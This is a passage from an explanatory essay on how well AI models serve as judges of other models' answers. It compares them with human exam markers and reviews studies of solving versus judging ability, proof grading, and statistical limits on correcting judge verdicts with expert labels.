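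The firms' own records contained a better predictor. Salespeople who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues went on to be better managers, but they weren't consistently more likely to be promoted. Managing people is more like working with them than like selling, so this result fits the pattern in licensing exams, where tests often best predicted the behaviour they had sampled.

The firms may still have had a good reason to promote people for their sales. The prospect of promotion makes people work harder, and Benson and colleagues think that firms may accept worse managers in return. Firms gave sales less weight when the new manager would have a large team, where a bad choice does more harm. This reason doesn't apply to a developer choosing an AI judge, because the prospect of being chosen won't make a model solve more problems.

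The study is better evidence about supervision than about grading. Sales managers coach people, set targets and assign territories, and someone could be bad at all of that while still recognising a good sales pitch. The study is most relevant to AI judges meant to help another model improve. The exam markers are a closer comparison for judges that only mark answers right or wrong.

### How exam boards qualify markers

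Large exam boards don't assume that someone who knows a subject can mark it. A board that marks on screen typically works as follows.

1. Senior examiners mark a sample of real answers and agree on what each deserves. These marks become the standard for everyone else.
2. New markers study the mark scheme and practise on some of these answers, then compare their marks with the agreed ones and read the reasons for them.
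3. Each marker grades a qualifying set without seeing the agreed marks. The board accepts only those who come close enough. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*, an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, calls the permitted range of marks around the senior examiner's the "tolerance".
4. During live marking, the software slips in answers that senior examiners have already marked. AQA calls these seeds. They look like any other answer, so the marker can't take special care over them.
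5. If a marker strays outside the tolerance too often, the board stops them and a supervisor goes over the errors. A marker who doesn't improve is removed, and others mark the affected answers again.

The training matters more for some markers and questions than for others. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, another Cambridge Assessment paper, describes research in which a training meeting had little effect on how reliably experienced biology examiners marked. In a comparison of experienced mathematics and physics examiners with graduates who had never taught or marked, the meeting made much more difference on questions that required complex judgments.

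Hidden answers that already have a mark, called seeds, catch markers who qualify and then drift, as people do when they get tired or gradually become more lenient. But this takes time. Suppose a sound marker is outside the tolerance on 5% of seeds and a drifted marker on 20%, and the board stops anyone who misses at least three of twenty. It will stop about 79% of drifted markers and, by mistake, about 8% of sound ones. If one answer in twenty is a seed, a marker grades about 400 answers before completing that check. More seeds would make the check faster, but the board would have to pay for more repeat marking.

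Boards also keep inviting reliable markers back and drop poor ones, which may make experience look more valuable than it is. Royal-Dawson and Baird describe a study in which years of marking experience was the only personal characteristic associated with better marking, but the experienced markers may have been good from the start.

The whole procedure assumes that marking has to be observed. People taking a subject exam write their own answers, so they never have to decide whether a strange answer deserves credit, apply a standard they disagree with, or be as strict with the four-hundredth answer as with the first. A board can see how well someone does these things from their marking, and a few boards have relied heavily on this evidence. By 2006, people applying to mark Queensland's core skills test didn't have to show subject knowledge. They had to do well on trial tasks, and for one paper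 they also took tests of verbal and quantitative ability.

The procedure measures agreement with the senior examiners, which is the right standard if they are right. If they overlook a valid solution, the board will train its markers to reject it, and anyone who gives it credit will score worse against the hidden answers. The results also apply only to the kind of question marked, so doing well on short reading questions doesn't show that someone is ready to mark essays on Shakespeare.

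## Solving a task and judging someone else's answer

Studies of human markers mostly compare people with different backgrounds, because markers rarely sit the exam they mark. But researchers can have an AI model answer a question and then mark another model's answer to the same question, and repeat this thousands of times. They can therefore directly test the third premise, that being able to do a task brings the ability to judge it.

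### Four abilities

A model that corrects another model's work may need to solve the task itself, judge the other model's answer, find the error in an answer it rejects, and fix that error.

Judging whether an answer is correct, locating its error and correcting it are separate abilities, and a model can have some without the others. If a judge guesses at random between "correct" and "incorrect", it will be right about half the time without locating any errors. A judge that ignores a faulty answer and writes its own may correct the result without identifying the error.

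*FaithSieve* (2026), a paper on checking mathematical proofs, therefore scores verdicts and error location separately. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that a judge correctly classifies as valid or invalid. Exact accuracy also requires the judge to name the first faulty step in an invalid proof. If a proof goes wrong at step 4 and the judge rejects it over a harmless remark in step 7, the judge gets credit for binary accuracy only.

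### When checking is easier than doing

People usually expect good solvers to be good judges because checking an answer seems easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone told they are 83 and 97 can check by multiplying them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factoring as an example, along with algorithm design, where timing a program takes far less skill than inventing it.

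Formal proofs are another good example, because a program can check them and nobody has to trust a model's verdict. On 29 October 2026, four models tied at 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which asks models for formally verified proofs.

Unlike in these cases, no mechanical procedure can settle whether a long proof in ordinary language is valid. Its author can choose the approach they know best, but the judge has to follow that approach and be right about every step. Suppose a valid proof has 50 steps, and the judge wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps. If these mistakes are independent, the judge will accept the proof only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). A more lenient judge would accept more valid proofs, but would also be more likely to miss an invalid step, such as taking the largest member of a set that may not have one. A real gap can be hard to notice because good proofs often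 leave out obvious steps.

Gaps in a proof are harder to notice when the mathematics is unfamiliar. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that formal-sounding "pseudoproofs" can easily deceive models in areas they don't know. A standard AI judge in the paper found the errors in eight of ten invalid proofs, but ten proofs are too few to estimate an error rate.

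### Eleven judges and the questions they could solve

Lin and colleagues tested the third premise on 21 tasks. Fourteen were subjects from *MMLU-Pro*, three were sets of arithmetic problems, and four used conversations for which people had recorded their preferences. Eleven judges from the Gemini, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families first answered 100 questions per task. Then, reasoning step by step and without an answer key, they marked the answers that three generally weaker models had given to the same questions.

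Across models, better solvers were generally better judges. Each judge also did much better on questions that it had solved itself. On *MMLU-Pro*, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on the questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the rest. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts.)

This comparison makes solving seem more important than it is. The weaker candidates usually also fail the questions that the judge fails, so fewer of the answers to those questions are right, and that alone lowers F1. A judge that accepts every right answer and 40% of wrong ones has an F1 of 95% if 80% of the answers are right, but 56% if 20% are right.

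Lin and colleagues therefore removed the effect of the candidate's correctness. For each question, let *G* be 1 if the judge solves it, *J* be 1 if the judge marks the candidate's answer correctly, and *A* be 1 if the candidate's answer is right. If *r*<sub>GJ</sub> is the ordinary correlation between *G* and *J*, and likewise for the other pairs, then the partial correlation is

*r*<sub>GJ·A</sub> = (*r*<sub>GJ</sub> − *r*<sub>GA</sub>*r*<sub>JA</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>GA</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>JA</sub>²))

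For example, suppose a model's success at solving a task and its success at judging a candidate's answer correlate at 0.4, and each correlates at 0.5 with the candidate being right. Controlling for whether the candidate is right, the partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2, so half of the original correlation came from the candidate's answers.

The paper's main results include this correlation for each of the eleven judges on three datasets, 33 in all. Twenty-five were below 0.3, and the other eight were between 0.3 and 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge answers is largely independent of its ability to solve the task.

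Better solvers are better judges, which is consistent with the two abilities being only weakly related on individual questions. For example, one model might solve 50% of questions and judge 70% of answers correctly, while another solves 80% and judges 85% correctly. If neither model judges more accurately on the questions it can solve than on the ones it can't, the correlation within each model is zero, but the better solver is still the better judge. Whatever improved the second model's solving, such as more knowledge or more careful reasoning, may also have improved its judging.

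The correlation across models is the one that matters for choosing a judge. The correlation across questions shows how much more to trust a judge's verdict when it can solve the question, and even a low correlation can reflect a useful difference. If a judge solves 70% of questions, and its verdicts are right 85% of the time on those and 65% of the time on the others, the correlation between solving and judging is only about 0.22. Most people would consider a 20-point difference in accuracy important, so "largely independent" is too strong a conclusion from correlations of this size. Some of the arithmetic results are also unreliable, because the best judges solved nearly every problem and left few failures to compare.

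### Why judges accept wrong answers

A judge that can solve a question may still accept a wrong answer to it. On *MMLU-Pro* questions that the judge had solved and the candidate had not, even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% when judging the candidate's answers. On a set of creative-writing tasks, the share of answers that the judges accepted was 23 to 36 percentage points higher than the share that was correct, a larger gap than on *MMLU-Pro*.

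One reason is that a judge reads the candidate's argument before deciding, and may adopt its mistakes. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines flawed proofs that models had accepted. In one case, OpenAI's freely downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B repeated an invalid combination of inequalities and approved it. In another, it identified a gap in an argument, made up the missing justification and passed the proof. Both failures were common in all the models studied.

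The invented justification shows how skill at solving a task could make a judge too lenient. A judge that can easily fill a gap in an answer may not mark the answer down for it. Human readers also fill gaps, which is often the right way to read a colleague's draft, but a grader has to assess what is actually written.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models often miss local errors in nearly correct solutions and are more reliable at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones.

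### Giving the judge its own answer

Lin and colleagues also showed each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were above 0.5. They recommend this method for choosing judges when no answer key is available, because solving accuracy then becomes a good guide to judging accuracy.

Much of this increase comes from the method itself. A judge that accepted any answer matching its own and rejected all others would be right whenever it had solved the question. Otherwise, it would reject every right answer and accept any wrong answer identical to its own. Its solving and judging accuracy would therefore be strongly correlated even if it never read the candidate's reasoning.

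A stronger correlation therefore does not mean better judging. On *MMLU-Pro*, the reference improved judging only for models that solved more than about half of the questions themselves, and Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ elsewhere. They warn that a judge with a wrong reference can penalise a correct answer because it differs from the reference. The method is also best suited to questions with a single short answer, rather than tasks such as proving a theorem, where two valid answers may have almost nothing in common.

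### Studies that find a strong link

Some studies have found a much closer relationship between solving and judging. Lin and colleagues cite *JudgeBench*, a benchmark by Tan and colleagues, as reporting a strong correlation. They point out that choosing the better of two answers, as judges do in *JudgeBench*, resembles answering a multiple-choice question. A model that can solve the problem can often pick the winner without examining the reasoning in either answer, so Lin and colleagues had their own judges mark one answer at a time.

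Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, studied everyday requests, which often have no single right answer. They ranked 15 models by how good their responses were, and again by how well they judged responses. The correlation between the two rankings, which they call generation-evaluation consistency, was 0.84 on one collection of requests and 0.97 on another, *Arena-Hard*.

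The study's design favours a high correlation. GPT-4o's preferences determined which responses were better and also served as the gold labels for the judging test, so any model with similar preferences would do well in both rankings. The researchers also discarded the comparisons on which GPT-4o's preference changed when the two responses swapped places. These made up 58% of one collection and 51% of the other, and the correlation dropped significantly when they were included. Leaving out close calls is reasonable when the gold labels are uncertain, but a model used as a judge has to decide them too.

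Human preferences provide a better check. Liu and colleagues combined scores from their judging test with scores from *IFEval*, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, and compared the combined results with a public leaderboard based on people's votes. The rank correlation was 0.94 across 23 models. A model's judging score can therefore help predict how much people like its responses, although *IFEval* also contributed to the correlation.

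The 15 models also varied widely in size, and a wide range of ability strengthens a correlation. Almost any sensible test will rank a very large model above a very small one. A correlation of 0.97 across all 15 therefore doesn't show that the same measure can help a developer choose among three leading models, which are harder to tell apart.

### Reading code without running it

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* claims the opposite, that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks. It found this in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and problems with several steps. But accuracy at checking is hard to compare with accuracy at solving. A model that guesses will judge half the answers correctly in an even mix of right and wrong ones, but will solve only a tenth of questions with ten options. Whether judging is harder than solving also depends partly on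 whose wrong answers the researchers chose for the judge to check.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models as judges of programming tasks. Running the code would have made checking easy, but the judges could only read it. In each of 5,352 comparisons, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect response to the same task and had to pick the correct one. The researchers determined which response was correct using unit tests (automatic checks that a program gives the right outputs) or known outputs.

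Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82%, the highest score, where guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59%. Several models trained specifically as judges also scored below 60%, while Qwen3-8B, a small general model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 66%. On the hardest code-writing comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 62% and many judges scored below 50%, but the researchers had chosen those comparisons partly because strong judges got them wrong.

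Judges' verdicts also depended on features that don't affect whether code works. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%. Removing comments from the code made most judges less accurate, perhaps because comments explain the program, but this also means that an author's explanations can influence the verdict.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones will probably do better. *CodeJudgeBench* also didn't measure how well the judges could solve the problems themselves, so it can't show that they were worse at judging code than at writing it. It does show how much accuracy a judge loses without a tool. Running unit tests takes little intelligence and produced most of the study's gold labels, while models trained to judge did only slightly better than guessing.

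### Difficulty, candidates and subject matter

Zhou and colleagues help explain why these studies disagree. They had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then judge one another's answers without an answer key. They measured each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

Averaged over all the problems, better solvers were better judges, but the relationship changed with difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty it was nearly linear, with correlations above 0.9. On hard mathematics, the average of the judges' accuracy on right answers and their accuracy on wrong answers levelled off at about 65%, however well they solved problems. On easy problems, several models solved nearly everything but differed widely as judges. A benchmark on which all the leading models get about 95% therefore can't show which of them judges best.

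Harder problems mainly made judges reject more correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found cases in which a judge had worked out its own wrong solution and marked the candidate down for disagreeing with it. Lin and colleagues identified the same risk in giving judges their own answers, and some judges evidently produce such answers without being asked.

How well judges caught wrong answers depended mostly on which model had written them, because stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect. Task difficulty had no consistent effect. Lin and colleagues used candidate models weaker than most of their judges, which may have made the judging easier than it would be for a leading model's answers.

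The subject also matters. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking improved results more in logic and mathematics than in tasks that rely on recalling facts. A judge can often test a calculation by working through it, but if it doesn't know the year of a treaty, it can't work that out from the answer.

A model can grade reliably with an expert's notes even if it grades poorly without them. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B both ways. When the model judged university-level proofs on its own, it rejected only 39% of the invalid ones. When it had an expert's analysis of a proof and only had to decide how well another judge's report matched that analysis, it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

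### Wrong answers from better models

A judge can also rank models well but mark individual answers poorly. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had eight models solve maths problems and then choose between pairs of one another's solutions. The four larger judges nearly always preferred the better model overall. But when the better model was wrong and the weaker one was right, they often chose the wrong answer. The gap in ability between the two models being compared explained more than 69% of the variation in the judges' accuracy.

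Stephan and colleagues suspect that the judges relied on writing style. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the numbers in the two solutions or hid them, and the judges often kept their original choice. A judge that was following the calculations should usually have changed its choice.

An example shows how this could go unnoticed. Suppose the stronger model is right and the weaker one wrong on 250 questions, and the reverse is true on 50. A judge that recognises the stronger model's style and always chooses it will rank the models correctly and be right on 250 of the 300 questions, or 83%. That would satisfy someone who wanted only the ranking, but the judge will be wrong on all 50 questions where the weaker model was right, so it can't help correct the stronger model's mistakes.

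The best judge in the study, Qwen 2 72B, chose the right answer in 86% of such comparisons on grade-school arithmetic and 80% on competition problems. It was the only judge whose choices were reliably more accurate than always taking the answer from the better of the two models. The models are old, but any judge validated only by the rankings it produces could have the same weakness.

### Grading mathematical proofs

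Proofs are a demanding test of judging because a proof can reach a correct conclusion and still be invalid. Kong and colleagues compared proving and judging on the same material. Their full judging test had 888 proofs written by AI models, with errors marked by experts. They also asked the eleven judges to write their own proofs for 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The table shows six of the judges. A rejection counts only if the judge's reasons agree well enough with the experts'.

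| Judge | Own proofs judged valid | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 62% | 53% | 64% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 68% | 63% | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 99% | 41% | 58 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% | 68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6% | 96% | 32% | 49 |
| Rank correlation with proving, all eleven | | −0.49 | 0.78 | 0.21 |

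The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the two middle columns, an average pulled towards the lower figure. It was only weakly related to proving ability. GLM-5.2 had the highest balanced score but proved far fewer theorems than GPT-5.5.

The separate columns show that better provers caught more invalid proofs but tended to reject more valid ones. The researchers analysed 95 cases from the full test in which GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a valid proof, and in 94 of them it had been too strict about things like conventional omissions or harmless notation. Naik and colleagues also found that small models accepted flawed proofs more often than leading ones, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but the two groups' rates of rejecting valid proofs differed by only 1.1 points. A high mathematics score may therefore be a reasonable guide if the main concern is accepting flawed proofs, but a poor one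 if rejecting valid ones matters as much.

These correlations come from only eleven judges, two of which were the same model at different levels of effort. The weak correlation of 0.21 has a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.4 to 0.7, so it is compatible with a fairly strong link. The interval for 0.78 is about 0.35 to 0.94, so the evidence for a link between proving and catching errors is much stronger. The proving scores also came from an AI judge, though the researchers had checked it against experts.

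That judge is the best evidence that solving ability isn't essential. Kong and colleagues built it from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which could prove only 27% of the undergraduate problems and 17% of the doctoral ones. They trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, and had it check each proof eight times, accepting only those that passed every time. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it reached a balanced score of 82 for verdicts alone, while GPT-5.5, the best prover in the study, reached 71. The test is small, and the training may have included other proofs of the same problems, so the advantage could shrink on new problems.

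A judge's instructions can affect its accuracy as much as the choice of model. Naik and colleagues compared six models on proofs from mathematical olympiads, using three sets of instructions. The best model averaged 87.7% accuracy and the worst 76.6%, a gap of only about 11 points (with correct and incorrect proofs weighted equally). Changing the instructions lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by as much as 27%. Strict step-by-step instructions led models to reject many correct proofs, perhaps because they flagged steps that were justified later in the proof. Combining twelve checks under varied instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs, close to that of the leading models.

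An official solution and a marking scheme also make cheap judges more competitive. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave both to three inexpensive models. Two of them agreed with human pass/fail decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at between a hundredth and a quarter of the cost. When a proof had to pass all three models to be accepted, 14.5% of the accepted proofs were ones that people had failed. That error rate might be tolerable in a benchmark but not in a mathematics journal.

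Awarding partial credit is harder than deciding whether a proof passes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six American olympiad problems, making 48 flawed or incomplete proofs with marks from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. With ordinary grading methods, the AI judges stayed below 0.70 even when given the official solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them.

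The judges erred in different directions. On average over the 48 proofs, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 marks too many and Kimi K2.5 about 2.2 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. Some smaller models, including GPT-5 mini, graded better without the official solution, apparently because they couldn't follow it and made things up. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from about 0.45 to 0.63 when it had to argue for each possible mark and then rate those arguments.

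The study used only six problems, and stronger models have since appeared, so it doesn't settle how well today's best models grade. Its results also conflict less with Grayzel's than they seem to. A judge that gives a nearly worthless proof 5 out of 7 has made a serious grading error, but it has still correctly failed the proof if only full marks count as a pass.

### Finding the error and repairing it

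A judge can correctly reject a proof without finding the error. In the full test by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of invalid proofs, but only 55% when its reasons also had to match the experts'. Its reasons were therefore wrong or incomplete for about a quarter of the invalid proofs it rejected. Across all the judges, requiring sound reasons lowered the share of invalid proofs caught by an average of 12.3 percentage points. A rejection for the wrong reason does little harm if the judge only filters proofs, but a candidate that has to revise its proof using the judge's comments may change a sound step and leave the faulty one alone.

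Judges that find an error can still misjudge its importance. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a model's grading with that of graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The two groups of assistants agreed on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time. When assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed a mistake, whereas the model had often found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the assistants did. The model also required students to spell out more of their reasoning, and it sometimes marked down a solution for taking a different approach from the instructor's.

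The stricter grader may be right, as with the doctors who rated trainees harshly. But whether an omission is minor depends on the course's standards, which a model can't work out from the mathematics alone. Kong and colleagues addressed this by having experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones such as slips in notation. The experts also read each proof in full, because the first error is often trivial and the one that matters comes later.

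Repair is easiest to test when something other than a model can check the result. For one part of *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang and colleagues gave models faulty programs and their error messages, asked for corrected versions, and ran unit tests to see which worked. They used the results to test judges, not to rank the models that made the repairs. Judges were generally better at choosing the working repair than at choosing between two new programs, probably because they also saw the original code and its error message.

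A correct final answer is weaker evidence that a model has repaired an error than a working program is. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) plants errors in models' reasoning about maths problems and examines whether they detect the errors and correct them in the final answer. A model could reach the right answer by fixing the faulty step, or by abandoning the argument and starting again. Either is fine for a user who only wants the answer, and the model's solving score should be a good guide to how often it succeeds. But a fresh solution doesn't show an author whether their own proof can be saved.

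Asking for a repair can also improve a judge's verdicts. In one of their instructions, Naik and colleagues told the judge to repair the proof first and to reject it if the repair needed anything substantial. This made use of the models' tendency to fill gaps without mentioning them, by requiring the judge to write down what it added.

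## Judging a candidate that is better than the judge

The fourth premise, that a judge's accuracy holds for candidates stronger than itself, matters most when a developer releases a new leading model, because the judges available to grade it are mostly older models that are probably worse at the tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that judges have more trouble detecting stronger models' mistakes, so the raw verdicts may be unreliable. But a developer can ask experts to check a small sample of the verdicts and use these gold labels to correct the rest. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the candidate, its verdicts can at best halve the number of gold labels needed.

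### Bias and agreement

Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge either accepts or rejects it. Let *b* be the candidate's true score, *p* the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *q* the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's bias is the score it reports minus the true score:

bias = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

The first term is the false accepts and the second is the false rejects. The agreement rate, another name for judging accuracy, is

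agreement = *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*

For example, suppose a candidate is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, the judge would give the following verdicts.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate is 85%. The judge reports a score of 87%, so its bias is −3 points. Many developers would be happy with this judge. Dorner and colleagues quote the same agreement rate between AI judges and experts on *MT-Bench*, a benchmark that compares chat models' responses.

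### Correcting verdicts with gold labels

The simplest correction is to have experts label a random sample of the answers, measure the judge's bias on that sample, and subtract it from the judge's score for all the answers. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If the 1,000 answers in the table were the labelled sample, the judge's bias would be −3 points, so a score of 87% would become 90%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is.

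A score corrected for the judge's bias can still be less precise than one based on the gold labels alone. The judge is wrong about 150 of the 1,000 answers, while the candidate gets only 100 wrong, so the judge's bias is harder to measure than the candidate's score. With 1,000 gold labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected score has a 95% margin of error of ±2.4 points, compared with ±1.9 points for the gold labels alone.

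The solution is to give the verdicts less weight:

estimate = score on labelled answers + *λ* × (judge's acceptance rate on all answers − its acceptance rate on labelled answers)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best value is about 0.24. Suppose experts find that 91% of the labelled answers are right, and the judge accepts 89% of them but only 87% of all answers. This gap suggests the labelled answers were probably a little better than average, so the estimate falls by 0.24 times the 2-point difference, to about 90.5%.

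How much this helps depends on *r*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With the best weight and unlimited verdicts, each gold label is worth

1 / (1 − *r*²)

labels used without a judge. If *m* is the score that the judge reports, then

*r*² = (*p* + *q* − 1)² × *b*(1 − *b*) / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

The quantity *p* + *q* − 1 is Youden's J, which is 0.3 here, so *r*² = 0.3² × 0.09 / 0.1131, or about 0.07. An evaluation that would need 1,000 gold labels without the judge still needs about 930 with it, even if the judge grades millions of answers for free.

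Dorner and colleagues prove that, with the same random sample, no method that is right on average can be more precise than the weighted correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also conclude that it is the most efficient correction for accept-or-reject verdicts.

Chen and colleagues also show that even the unweighted correction is more precise than the formula that Lee and colleagues recommend, which recovers the true score by dividing by Youden's J. In the example, applying that formula with the judge's error rates estimated from 1,000 gold labels would give a margin of 6.7 points, because dividing by a J of 0.3 magnifies every error in those rates. The formula can at least reuse error rates measured on another candidate, though Fiedler's results show that they may not carry over.

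### The factor of two

Dorner and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that *r*² is at most one half when the judge's agreement rate is at least one half and no higher than the candidate's score. Such a judge therefore at best doubles the value of each gold label.

The table shows why the limit exists. The candidate is right 90% of the time, so someone who accepted every answer unread would agree with the gold labels 90% of the time. The judge agrees only 85% of the time because it rejects 90 right answers and 40 wrong ones. In general, a judge does no better than accepting everything exactly when it rejects at least as many right answers as wrong ones. So under the theorem's condition, a rejected answer is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

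The most informative judge that meets this condition would reject all 100 wrong answers and 100 of the right ones. Its *r*² would be 0.44, which would reduce the number of gold labels needed from 1,000 to about 560. If the candidate made fewer errors, such a judge's *r*² would be closer to one half but never reach it. The theorem also requires agreement of at least one half, because a judge that was nearly always wrong would be very informative to anyone who reversed its verdicts.

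A judge can save far fewer gold labels when it makes the same mistakes as the candidate. Suppose that, on a set of yes-or-no questions, the candidate is right whenever the judge is right, and sometimes when the judge is wrong. The judge then shares all the candidate's mistakes and marks them as correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge, if it answers more than half the questions correctly, can reduce the number of gold labels needed by a factor of at most 1.125, so an evaluation that needed 1,000 labels would still need at least 889.

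The limit loosens gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, each gold label can be worth up to four, and if it makes a quarter as many, up to eight. A judge therefore doesn't suddenly become useless when a new candidate overtakes it. Halving the cost of expert labelling would also be worthwhile. But none of these gains would let a developer replace thousands of expert labels with a few dozen.

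### What a high agreement rate guarantees

A judge with a high agreement rate can still report inaccurate scores. If the rate is 85%, the judge is wrong about 15% of answers. Those errors could all be false accepts, all false rejects or any mixture, so the bias in a candidate's score could be anywhere from −15 to +15 points. The bias could also be positive for one candidate and negative for another, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only for candidates whose true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99% on every candidate.

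This is a worst case. A judge that makes similar errors on all the candidates will usually rank them correctly, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge's errors are similar across candidates.

A judge can have high agreement and no bias while providing no information about which answers are right. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of answers at random, without reading them, and the candidate is right 95% of the time. The judge will agree with the gold labels on 90.5% of answers and report the correct score. But its verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right, so *r*² is zero and using the judge doesn't reduce the number of gold labels needed. A developer who already knew that the bias was zero could use the score, but finding that out would take as many gold labels as measuring the score directly.

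Conversely, a judge that is often wrong can rank models well. In one simulation on *MMLU*, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues used a judge that picked the correct answer only 60% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise. It ranked the models almost perfectly because its errors didn't favour any of them.

Youden's J is a better guide than agreement. Dorner and colleagues prove that for a judge that does better than chance, *r*² lies between 4*b*(1 − *b*)J² and J, or between 0.03 and 0.3 in the worked example. In their tests, the saving was usually close to the one implied by the lower limit. These results support Collot and colleagues' advice to choose judges by Youden's J, but the same J gives a smaller saving when nearly all the candidate's answers are right.

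### How a ranking can reverse

A weak judge can rank candidates that are more accurate than itself in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and accepts any candidate's answer that matches its own. Three candidates each get all of those 80 right and some of the other 20.

| | True score | Right where the judge is wrong | Wrong where the judge is wrong | Score the judge reports |
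|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge itself | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Candidate A | 85 | 5 | 15 | 95 |
| Candidate B | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Candidate C | 95 | 15 | 5 | 85 |

Each extra question a candidate gets right is one on which it now disagrees with the judge, so its reported score falls by a point. The judge's agreement rate is 80% for every candidate, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Candidate B's reported score is correct, but only because ten false accepts cancel ten false rejects. Asking more questions of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

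A better-than-chance judge with the same error rates for every candidate would have ranked them in the correct order. This judge reverses the order because it accepts 94% of candidate A's right answers but only 84% of candidate C's.

The example assumes that a better model correctly answers every question that a weaker one does. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research on classifiers in which this was mostly true. With more than two possible answers, a judge and a candidate can give different wrong answers, so a complete reversal is less likely.

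In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which got 79% on *MMLU*, to rank the ten leading models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. The ranking changed a lot but didn't reverse. Llama was one of the ten and was bound to come first because it agreed with all its own answers.

With enough gold labels, the corrected scores put the candidates in the right order. If two candidates answered the same questions, a developer can often save more labels by estimating the gap between them directly, because some of the judge's errors cancel. Dorner and colleagues warn that this can require a different weight for each pair. The rankings may then be inconsistent, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

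### Savings measured on real models

In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, judges rarely made one gold label worth more than two. On *MMLU*, this happened only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The value stayed below two when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, even though that model was also weaker than its judge. On *MT-Bench*, where experts and GPT-4 chose between pairs of responses, the value approached two for some of the six models but never reached it.

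Dorner and colleagues also used the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave to each possible answer instead of a plain accept or reject. This reduced the number of labels needed for every candidate. With the judge, each label was worth slightly more than two labels without it when the candidate was Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but still less than two when the candidate was the stronger Claude 3.5. A version of the theorem covers such graded verdicts, but only for the weighted correction.

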